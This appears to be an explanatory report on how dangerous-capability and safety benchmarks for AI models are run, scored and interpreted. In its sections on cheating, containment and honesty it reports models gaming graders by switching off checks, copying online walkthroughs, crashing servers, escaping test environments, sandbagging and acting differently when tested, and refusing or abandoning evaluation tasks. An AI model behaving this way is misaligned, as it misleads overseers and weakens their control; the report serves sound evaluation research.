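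Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial tested mid-2025 models used by people with four hours of training in using them. It can't show that the need for laboratory skill will keep protecting the public from novices with better models, and its upper limit of 2.62 does not apply to those models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

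The trial could also have made the work look easier than it would be for an attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials or join the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker with more time might learn to use the models better. METR says it isn't yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. The safest conclusion is that a high score on a biology benchmark is not enough to establish that a model gives novices much practical help.

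### What most safety benchmarks measure

Benchmark scores are an incomplete guide to harm outside biology too. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for risks that the makers had defined in advance. Another 33 search for new forms of a known problem, and just two look for failures that nobody had foreseen. An evaluator with a specific threat model needs a test of a known risk, but it is a mistake to read a good score on that test as evidence that a model is safe in general.

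The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly on pass-fail rates. If a test includes both a rude joke and instructions for a weapon, such a rate counts each as one failure. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues describe how measurements can lose meaning as one proxy stands in for another. For example, halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

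The paper suggests partly correcting for this by multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. An older Claude model failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests, which made up 0.05% of use, so about 11 requests per million were unrefused self-harm requests. For violence and extremism, the rates were 19.4% and 0.79%, which gives about 1,500 per million. (The paper prints a figure more than seven times as high for violence, which doesn't follow from its formula.) This method is sensible for everyday harms, but without a measure of severity it would be misleading for catastrophic ones, because requests for help causing a pandemic are so rare that the product would be close to zero.

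*Bench-2-CoP* used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. On average, 61.6% of the questions that matched any category concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without people.

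That zero applies only to the six benchmarks, which cover social bias, common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge and difficult reasoning. None is a dedicated test of dangerous capabilities. The same paper records that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, the non-profit behind the VCT, but those tests aren't among the six. So the result shows that a developer can't meet the Code with popular general benchmarks, but not that relevant tests are missing.

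*Bench-2-CoP* also cites an earlier finding that general ability and scale often explain high scores on safety benchmarks. Researchers called this "safetywashing" because a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. A model might do better on a test of truthfulness just because it knows more facts. The finding predates the current models and may not apply to the tests in use today, but it is a reason to check each one.

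An evaluator can check this by comparing safety scores with general capability scores across many models. If the correlation between them is 0.9, general ability accounts for 81% of the variation in the safety scores (0.9 squared), and the test adds little information about safety. The same correlation would be useful in a relative capability assessment, where the evaluator wants an easily measured indicator of overall ability. A strong correlation doesn't prove that a safety test is bad, because more capable models may really be better at recognising dangerous requests, and their developers may have spent more on safeguards.

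Some threat models will have no good test. To decide which gap to fill first, an evaluator can multiply the probability of a harm by its severity and by the share of the problem that existing tests miss. Suppose two harms are equally severe, at 100 points. One has a 5% probability and tests miss 20% of it, so it scores 1.0. The other has a 2% probability and tests miss 90% of it, so it scores 1.8 and comes first. All these inputs are guesses, and the main benefit of writing them down is that other people can dispute them.

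### What an honesty test can stand for

Relevance is harder to establish for loss of control because there is no agreed sequence of steps comparable to laboratory work. In most accounts, a model must both be able to escape correction and act in ways its overseers would not allow. Tests of hacking or self-replication are relevant to that ability, while the honesty benchmark MASK is relevant to the behaviour.

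MASK pressures a model to lie and checks whether its answer contradicts the answer it gives in a neutral setting. The comparison separates lying from ignorance, since a mistaken model gives the same wrong answer both times. It also makes the score less likely to rise simply because a model is more accurate.

Honesty matters here because people often find out what a model has done by asking it. If an AI agent disables a monitoring program to finish a task faster, but admits this when asked, its overseer can fix the problem. A low score on MASK is a good reason not to rely on a model's own reports, but a high score is much weaker evidence that those reports can be trusted. The exercises are short and little is at stake in them, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

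A score on an honesty test supports different conclusions from a score on a capability test. If a model fails a fair test of biology, an evaluator has some reason to worry less. Failing an honesty test shows the bad behaviour itself, while passing one leaves most of the worry in place.

### When a weak proxy can still rule out a danger

Evaluators who use benchmarks can reasonably reply that a proxy can clear a model without capturing the whole harm, provided it measures an easy prerequisite for that harm. For example, a model that doesn't know what yeast is for can't help a beginner rescue a loaf of bread, and evaluators don't need a kitchen trial to establish that.

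The logic is sound only under certain conditions. Attackers must need the skill and have no other easy source of it, such as a textbook or another model with that skill. The test must be easier than the real task, so that a model that fails the test would also fail the task. The model must also have failed because it lacked the ability, not because it refused, deliberately underperformed, or lacked tools that an attacker would give it.

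A hypothetical example shows how much this last condition matters. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass an easy test 99% of the time, and a harmless one 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.6%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 29%, because most harmless models also pass. But if the evaluator's poor prompting lowers a dangerous model's pass rate to 80%, and the rate for harmless models stays at 60%, a failure leaves an 11% chance of danger, about 18 times higher than with good prompting.

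Developers often use expert performance as the threshold and take a result well below it as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only when a novice with a model approaches expert level. An attacker who can try many times may succeed with less skill than that. The conclusion can also become outdated, because a model that fails with today's tools may pass with next year's. This is a particular concern when a developer has released a model for anyone to download, because the developer can't take it back.

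Biology benchmarks can no longer do much to rule out risks from the most capable models. METR observes that developers could once cite below-expert scores to help rule out a risk, but that models now beat experts on most of these tests. An easy test can still rule out the risk from a small or weak model that fails it. If a model passes, the evaluator needs a harder test or a trial with people, because passing an easy test neither rules out the risk nor shows that the model is dangerous.

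## Can the benchmark be run, and can its score be trusted?

A benchmark is testable only if the evaluator can run it and interpret its score correctly. Even a benchmark that measures the right skill is no use to an evaluator who can't obtain its tasks, afford the run, or find a safe place to run it. After the run, the evaluator has to check for problems that make the score misleading or hard to interpret. The model may have refused to try, or the grader may have marked good work as bad or used a wrong answer key. There may also be too few questions to rule out luck, or no human score to compare with the model's.

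### Access, cost and a safe place to run the test

To run a multiple-choice test, an evaluator needs the questions, the answers and a connection to the model. A hacking test also requires computers for the model to attack, tools to attack them with, and software that connects the model to both. According to UK AISI, developers of these tests keep rebuilding this setup in slightly different ways, and other teams struggle to reproduce their results. The institute has developed a standard framework, Inspect Cyber, to reduce the problem.

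Some published tasks are hard to run even with the equipment in place. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, but the Future of Life Institute records one developer using 39 in 2025. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives results for 37, because the company had trouble implementing the other three. For later models Anthropic ran only 35, according to hugobowne's notes on the company's results, titled *Cybench*. These scores therefore come from slightly different tests.

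The cost of running a benchmark depends on how many attempts the evaluator gives the model at each task. On CyberGym, in which models reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, Anthropic paid about $45 to let its model attempt one task 30 times. That is cheap for an attacker with one target, but an evaluator with 1,000 such tasks would pay about $45,000 per model.

Fresh test material can cost far more. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no model can have read about it in training. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that testers have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, before the cost of running any tests. One AI company dismissed this concern and suggested that its model could look for new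 flaws on the open internet instead.

In 2026, AI agents in cyber tests reached real systems outside their test environments, so containment became a condition of running such tests. Saving money on containment would put other people's systems at risk, and an evaluator who can't confine the model shouldn't run the benchmark, however good it is. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure among its priorities. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, before release.

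Containment can also lower a score. A model without internet access can't look up a manual that a real attacker would download. Evaluators can put copies of ordinary reference material inside the sealed environment, but they have to guess which material the model will need.

### When a low score is really a refusal

A capability benchmark ends up measuring safeguards if the model refuses the tasks. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports an example from the institute's own tests, in which nine models each made ten attempts at 71 private hacking tasks. In about 30% of its attempts, one model did almost nothing except apologise and decline, often through the tool for submitting answers. The researchers concluded that they couldn't tell whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had refused.

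If a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks but refuses 30% of them, and the refused tasks are no harder than the rest, it will score 42%. Counting only the tasks it attempted would give 60%, but that correction is wrong if the model refuses mainly the hardest or most dangerous tasks.

Repeating the test helps only if the refusals are random. A model with a 30% chance of refusing each attempt would refuse all ten attempts at a task about six times in a million, but more attempts won't help if the model always refuses the same tasks. The UK results look more like consistent refusal, since the refusing model barely used its programming tools on seven of ten unsolved tasks that the researchers examined closely.

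Some models gave up without refusing. They stopped using their tools, said the task was impossible, or asked the user for help. One wrote a long resignation letter. Different instructions might have kept these models working, so their scores may also understate their ability. Because refusal rates can differ between versions of one model, evaluators should record which version they tested. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025), for example, reports separately how often the programming interface and the web version answered harmful requests.

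### Why one model can have several Cybench scores

The top Cybench score in Concordia's report for the third quarter of 2025 was 40.0. At about the same time, Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cybench's public leaderboard lists Sonnet 4.5 at 55%, and TakeoverBench's *Cyber-offense* page, which tracks hacking ability, copies the leaderboard's figures.

| Reported by | Model | Score | Tasks | Attempts per task |
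|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Highest scorer | 40.0 | Not stated | Not stated |
| TakeoverBench, from the leaderboard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 40 | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 37 | 10 |

The number of attempts probably explains much of the gap, because Anthropic counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a similar gap, scoring 20% on the leaderboard and 35.9% in Anthropic's ten-attempt test.

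The three missing tasks matter less. Anthropic's 76.5% on 37 tasks is equivalent to solving about 28. On all 40, the model would have scored about 71% if it had failed the other three and about 78% if it had solved them.

A missing model probably doesn't explain the gap, because Concordia AI included a version of Sonnet 4.5 in the same report, at least for biology. But Concordia doesn't give the number of attempts, tools or budget behind the 40.0 in its summary, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the gap comes from each possible cause, such as refusals.

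More attempts usually raise a score by less than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. In CyberGym's search for previously unreported flaws, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 5% of software projects with one attempt and on just over 33% with 30. With an independent 5% chance per attempt on every project, 30 attempts would have succeeded on 79% of them (1 − 0.95³⁰). The real figure is lower because the model can find flaws in some projects within a few attempts but would probably never find any in others.

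A model's score also depends on how much it can spend. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the known flaws under the CyberGym leaderboard's limit of $2 per flaw, and 66.7% with no spending limit and 30 attempts. Anthropic argues that the higher figure is more realistic because attackers rarely stop at $2.

That argument is sound for an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is. An evaluator who wants to rank models has a good reason to give them all the same modest budget, as a leaderboard does, but identical settings may still suit some models better than others. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, government testers from several countries ran two models on Cybench and another hacking benchmark while varying the settings. One model became less accurate as they raised the "temperature", a setting that controls the randomness of its output, and the other hardly changed.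 Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The testers recommend first trying several settings on a few representative tasks, and warn that more capable models might make better use of a larger limit.

The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* notes that a model has completed every Cybench task. The argument over Cybench therefore matters less now, but the same differences will affect scores on harder tests.

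### Graders that make mistakes

AI models that grade free-text answers can be unreliable. In the same international exercise, testers asked two AI judges to decide whether agents had behaved safely in tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and compared their verdicts with people's. The judges disagreed with the people about 23% and 28% of the time. In most languages they were too lenient.

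A judge's errors distort a benchmark's score more when most of them push it in the same direction. For example, if 40 of 100 transcripts are safe, a judge that wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones and wrongly passes 30% of the unsafe ones will pass 36 safe transcripts and 18 unsafe ones. The agent's measured safety rate is then 54% instead of 40%. The judge is wrong on only 22 transcripts, but 18 of those errors raise the score and 4 lower it, which leaves it 14 points too high, and a larger test would have the same error.

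An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

In the example, that is (0.54 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.40. To estimate the error rates, people have to mark a sample of the same transcripts. They have to do this again for each new model, because a judge that is accurate on one model's writing style may be less accurate on another's.

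### Answer keys that are wrong

Even widely used benchmarks often contain errors. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software bugs, and automated tests check their fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, and found faults in about 30% of its tasks.

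OpenAI deliberately looked at problems that models failed, where faults are more likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all of SWE-bench Verified. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems out of 500, or 16%, which is still enough to hide any difference between two very good models. Faults in the benchmark also partly explain why models failed those problems.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors too. The research organisation Epoch AI found them in 42% of the problems and issued a corrected version in June 2026. Difficult questions are especially prone to errors because few people can check the answers. Dangerous-capability tests have the same weakness. For example, few people know enough virology to notice a mistake in a virology question.

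Faults in the test environment have much the same effect as a wrong answer key. In the international exercise, the two models ran into bugs in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed. Their scores may therefore be too low, although a better model could have worked around the bugs.

### When the model cheats

Models can also score too high by finding a way around the task. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the Center's old test logs for cheating. They call it "solution contamination" when a model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, such as an online walkthrough of a hacking challenge, and "grader gaming" when it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. For example, some models passed the checks on a coding test by switching them off.

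Cheating was rare on most of the Center's tests. On Cybench, at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success that depended on an answer from the internet. NIST traces these to four cases, three involving GPT-5 and one involving o3. On the Center's version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit publicly known software flaws, the rate was at least 4.8%. The models crashed the server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the flaw. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that success rates fell after the benchmark's makers later closed two loopholes in their own version.

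Cheating can be more common when the answers are easy to find. NIST cites a Scale AI test in which blocking just Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, reduced models' performance by about 15%.

Evaluators who find a cheating attempt have to decide how to score it, and their decision can change the benchmark score a little or a lot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports a small correction to the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. The company found nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended means, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

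METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended far more on how cheating was scored. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

The estimate moved so far partly because a time horizon can grow much faster than the success rate behind it. Suppose that each doubling of a task's length halves a model's odds of success. A model that completes 60% of eight-hour tasks has odds of 1.5 to 1, so its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 12 hours. If a different scoring rule raises its success rate on those tasks to 95%, the odds become 19 to 1 and the horizon becomes 152 hours. A 35-point increase in the success rate has made the horizon more than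 12 times as long. METR also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 270-hour figure is not a reliable measurement of what the model can do.

Neither rule is right for every purpose. A model that copies an online walkthrough hasn't shown that it could attack a target that has none. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. The crashed server is harder to classify, because the model didn't show the skill being tested, but crashing a hospital's server would still do harm. Evaluators should publish the score under both rules and describe what the model did.

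Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to state the rules in the task instructions, close loopholes, and use an AI tool to help search transcripts for cheating. Their tool became more reliable when they gave it the intended solutions. But published solutions can end up in training data, so NIST suggests that benchmark makers consider sharing them only on request.

### How many questions are enough

Even with a perfect grader and an honest model, a small test leaves a lot to chance. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

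1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

When a model answers half the questions correctly, the margin of error is about 15 points with 40 questions and about 3 points with 1,000. A model that gets 20 of 40 tasks right may have a true success rate anywhere from roughly 35% to 65% on tasks of that kind. An evaluator would need about 385 questions to reduce the margin to 5 points. Multiple-choice tests can easily include that many, but a hacking test with long tasks usually can't.

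A score of zero needs a different calculation, because the formula would give a margin of zero. Suppose a model fails 40 independent tasks. If its true success rate were 7%, the chance of 40 failures would be 0.93⁴⁰, or about 5.5%. So a model that scores zero could still have a true success rate of about 7%. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 77% chance of at least one success.

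Independence matters because 40 attempts at one task are much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of 40 tasks. Forty tasks that all depend on the same broken tool are hardly evidence at all.

### What modelling question difficulty adds

The simple formula treats all questions as interchangeable, although some are much harder than others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, while "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on all the similar questions that the makers could have written.

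An invented example shows the difference. A model averages 50% on 40 questions, but its chance of success varies widely between them, with a standard deviation of 40 points. The 95% margins are:

| What the evaluator wants to know | One attempt per question | Ten attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 40 questions | ±9 points | ±3 points |
| Accuracy on all similar questions | ±15 points | ±13 points |

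Ten attempts at each question give a precise estimate of the model's accuracy on these 40 questions, because they average out its inconsistency. They do little to improve the estimate for similar questions, because the evaluator still has only 40. An evaluator who wants to generalise would do better to spend the money on new questions, if possible. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The evaluator can then say that one model did better on the test, but not that it is better at that kind of task.

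Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a method that other fields already use. In its simplest form, the method gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance of a correct answer. A model with an ability of 1 facing a question with a difficulty of 2 has a 27% chance. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. When its assumptions are reasonable, this method gives narrower margins for generalized accuracy than simple averaging does.

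The difficulty estimates are also useful for checking the questions. If the best models fail a question that weaker ones get right, its answer key may be wrong. An expert still has to confirm which questions are faulty, but can use the estimates to decide which ones to check first.

It can also separate a model's inconsistency from differences between questions. The NIST researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks. On two tasks from one benchmark, a group of models averaged about the same score, 83%. On the table-reading task, models tended to get a given question right every time or wrong every time. On the logical arguments task, they were more likely to change their answer to the same question between attempts. An evaluator would therefore benefit more from extra attempts at each question on the logic task, and from extra questions on the table task.

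The method depends on more assumptions than a plain average, and no statistical method can broaden a narrow test. Cybench's tasks come from four hacking competitions, so the margin of error describes uncertainty about similar competition tasks. An attack on a real company may be quite different.

### Choosing a human score for comparison

The value of a human baseline depends on the conditions in which people took the test. Beating experts who had 15 minutes per question is a lower standard than "expert level" suggests.

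Evaluators sometimes estimate human performance instead of measuring it. Anthropic says that a skilled person would have needed at least an hour for one Cybench task that its model finished in 38 minutes. Such an estimate is helpful context, but it can't support a safety threshold.

People and models may also find different questions difficult. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, the NIST researchers found only a weak relationship between the difficulty labels that question writers chose and how difficult the questions were for models. Inaccurate labels could explain this. But if people and models do differ, a model could match the experts' average score while failing questions that experts find easy, and an attacker might need the knowledge those questions test.

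### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

Two research teams have tried to rate benchmarks for quality, so that evaluators don't have to check everything themselves. *BetterBench*, a 2024 Stanford paper by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 practices. The team interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers to draw up the list of practices. At least two reviewers gave each benchmark 0, 5, 10 or 15 points for each practice, with 15 meaning it fully met the standard. An average of 10 counted as reasonably good.

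The benchmarks scored highest on design, with an average of 10.7, and lowest on implementation, with 6.1. Fourteen of the 24 reported no measure of uncertainty, and 17 provided no easy way to reproduce their original results. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, scored lowest, at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. These ratings are two years old, and some of the benchmarks may have improved since.

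BetterBench gives every practice equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as involving experts. Its reviewers checked whether a benchmark's makers had explained what it measured, but not whether the explanation was true. A benchmark could therefore score well and still measure the wrong skill.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, a system that lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision and 196 ways to reduce those risks. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. A benchmark earns points for reducing either.

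A developer that can run a test as often as it likes can keep adjusting its model until the score improves. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts who can run the test on demand, which reduces the likelihood of this failure by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, has no such restriction and earns no points for this.

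BenchRisk converts the points into scores from 0 to 100 on five qualities: whether the benchmark covers what it should, whether users can understand it, whether its results are consistent, whether they are correct, and how long it will last. AILuminate had the highest average of the 26 benchmarks, at 74, although one of the BenchRisk researchers had also worked on it. Most scored low on longevity, largely because their makers had published the questions. Sixteen defined their subject too broadly for their questions to cover it.

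The two systems can disagree. BetterBench gives GPQA twice the score of MMLU, while BenchRisk gives them 43 and 40. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two sets of ratings. They suggest this is because BenchRisk assumes that developers may try to exploit a test and that users may not read the instructions. The BenchRisk ratings also involve a good deal of judgement. When five of the researchers separately rated one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 items.

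Neither team rated WMDP, LAB-Bench, the Virology Capabilities Test or Cybench, so an evaluator who wants to use them has to check them. An easy first check is to run the test on one model and read 30 of its failures, picked at random. If even a few are refusals, bugs or correct answers that the grader rejected, the score needs correcting. If none are, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of that model's failures have one of these causes.

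## Why prefer recent benchmarks, and when is an older one better?

A benchmark's questions stay the same while models improve, so over time even a well-made benchmark leaves less room to measure improvement and becomes more likely to appear in training data. How much this matters also depends on the model. A small model may struggle with a benchmark that is trivial for the best models, and a benchmark from 2023 won't be in the training data of a model whose data ends in 2022.

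### How quickly headroom disappears

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises Concordia AI's first monitoring report, which shows how much the top scores on three hacking tests rose in a year. The last column divides each rise by the room left for improvement at the start of the year.

| Test | Top score a year earlier | Top score in late 2025 | Headroom used up |
|---|---|---|---|
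| WMDP, computer security part | 68.9 | 88.0 | 61% |
| CyberSecEval 2, exploiting software flaws | 55.4 | 91.7 | 81% |
| Cybench | 25.0 | 40.0 | 20% |

At 15 points a year, scores on Cybench would have taken another four years to reach 100. But in April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it ran, in every one of ten attempts. The company called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". Differences in tools and settings probably explain part of the jump from 40, but once a model solves every task, the benchmark can't measure further improvement under any settings.

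Anthropic now puts more weight on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software. With one attempt per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. With that many tasks, the 16-point gap is about ten times its standard error, so the test still separates these models easily, but later models can improve on Mythos Preview's score by at most 17 points.

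Rapid progress makes it hard to predict how long a test will stay useful. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend. If a test's longest tasks are eight times as long as the best model can complete, models need three doublings to reach them, which takes 24 months at the first rate and about 14 at the second. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a new version of Mythos has completed all of AISI's simulated cyberattacks.

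METR has run short of difficult tasks too. To estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. If the model completes nearly all of them, its time horizon is beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the curve that METR fits. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated and says that METR needs longer ones. Longer tasks are slow to make because someone has to find out how long they take a skilled person. Timing three people on each of 20 forty-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

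Models have passed experts on many biology tests. On AISI's questions, experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models have since far surpassed them in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. But passing the experts doesn't mean a test is saturated. A model that scores 60% where experts score 38% can still improve by 40 points. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes the stronger claim that the publicly described biology benchmarks developers report have all saturated rapidly, including those designed to measure practical lab skills.

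Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, analysed individual tasks and found that many no longer provided useful information, but a group of difficult ones still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in tasks that may matter most for real-world risk. An overall score can hide differences on the difficult tasks. Suppose two models both get 160 easy questions right, but one answers 10 of 40 hard questions correctly and the other answers 30. They score 25% and 75% on the hard questions, but 85% and 95% overall.

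### A formula for saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the test seems to allow. If the scores are close together but well below that level, the paper calls it stagnation. A stagnant test may become useful again when someone builds a better kind of model. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as an example.

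The researchers' saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. For a test with n questions, they estimate the standard error of a score s as

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n^α)

The exponent α is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much the size of the test counts. The researchers use 0.5. If the top score is s₁ and the fifth is s₅, the remaining steps are

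SE of the difference = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the difference

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. The researchers label values from 0.01 up to 0.3 "low", 0.7 or more "high", and 0.9 or more "very high".

Consider a hacking test with 40 tasks on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth 87%:

| Step | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
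|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 6.3 | 40 |
| Standard error of the difference | 15.9 points | 6.3 points |
| R | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| S | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Label | High | Low |

The same scores can therefore make the benchmark look highly saturated or hardly saturated. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary formula for independent questions. The researchers chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the ordinary formula, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and almost never count as saturated. Some discount for size is reasonable, since 1,000 similar questions provide less information than 1,000 varied ones, but there is no particular reason for the discount to be a square root.

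Only 18.3% of the study's 60 benchmarks kept the same label when the researchers changed α from 0.5 to 1. Their ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. An evaluator can therefore use the index to compare benchmarks, but shouldn't reject one just because its S is above 0.7.

R is often easier to interpret than S. R must be at least 1.96 for 95% confidence that the best model is really better than the fifth. In the example, R is only 1.26 even with α at 1, so the label is "low" even though the test can't reliably separate the two models.

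The formula also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it takes the best model's score as the ceiling. If the top model scored 20% on the 40 tasks and the fifth scored 16%, S would be 0.97, even though every model fails at least four tasks in five. The evaluator therefore has to look at the scores themselves. For example, the similar scores that Concordia found on WMDP's chemistry questions show saturation only if they are near the maximum.

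### Does age predict saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied had high or very high saturation. Setting α to 1 would either lower that count or leave it unchanged, because it would shrink the standard error, which can only reduce the saturation score S.

Of the benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, though age predicted saturation more consistently in a joint analysis that also accounted for test size and other features. Because more than two in five of the newest benchmarks were already saturated, current scores show whether a benchmark is saturated much better than its release date does.

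The study also found that larger tests were less saturated. Part of this result follows from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower S. If the 40-task test had 160 tasks and the same scores, S would drop from 0.78 to 0.60 with α at 0.5. It doesn't follow that larger tests keep their headroom longer, but writing more questions is still good advice because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

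Private tests resisted saturation no better than public ones, and the researchers conclude that makers should not rely on secrecy alone to prevent it. But only four of the 60 tests were private. Even if secrecy halved the chance of saturation from 48% to 24%, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four were saturated, which would make secrecy look useless. Secrecy is also meant to stop models from memorising the answers. If models reach the top of a test they have never seen, they have probably acquired the skill.

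Tests written by experts tended to be less saturated than others of similar age. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, largely because they were newer, at 33 months old on average compared with 49. Free-text questions were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones.

The researchers chose text-only benchmarks, mostly ones in wide use, and did not select them for relevance to catastrophic risk. The results may therefore not apply to tests of laboratory skill or hacking. The sample may also understate the effect of age, because it includes only benchmarks with reasonably current results, and developers tend to stop reporting results on tests their models have mastered.

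### How test questions leak into training data

Benchmark questions can enter a model's training data by accident. Their creators put questions and answers online, researchers quote them in papers, and people post solutions on forums. A developer that collects text from the web will pick up some of this material, and removing exact copies leaves paraphrases and translations behind.

Some developers also train for a test on purpose. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 4, which Meta fine-tuned specifically for conversational benchmarks. A developer can even fit a model to a test without training on its questions, for example by trying ten training methods and keeping the one that produces the best score. Akhtar and colleagues think this kind of repeated optimisation helps explain why older tests saturate, though their data can't establish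 the cause.

The size of the distortion depends on how many questions have leaked. If a model has memorised a share c of the answers and gets a proportion p of the other questions right, its score is

c + (1 − c) × p

A model that would score 60% without memorising any answers scores 70% if it has memorised a quarter of them. Evaluators rarely know how many answers a model has memorised, but they can write new questions of the same kind and compare its scores on the two sets. This takes many questions. With 200 old and 200 new ones, the difference between 70% and 60% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so evaluators could easily miss a smaller effect. The new questions might also happen to be harder. To check, evaluators can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. If the older model scores about the same on both, the newer model's higher score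 on the old questions is probably due to memorisation.

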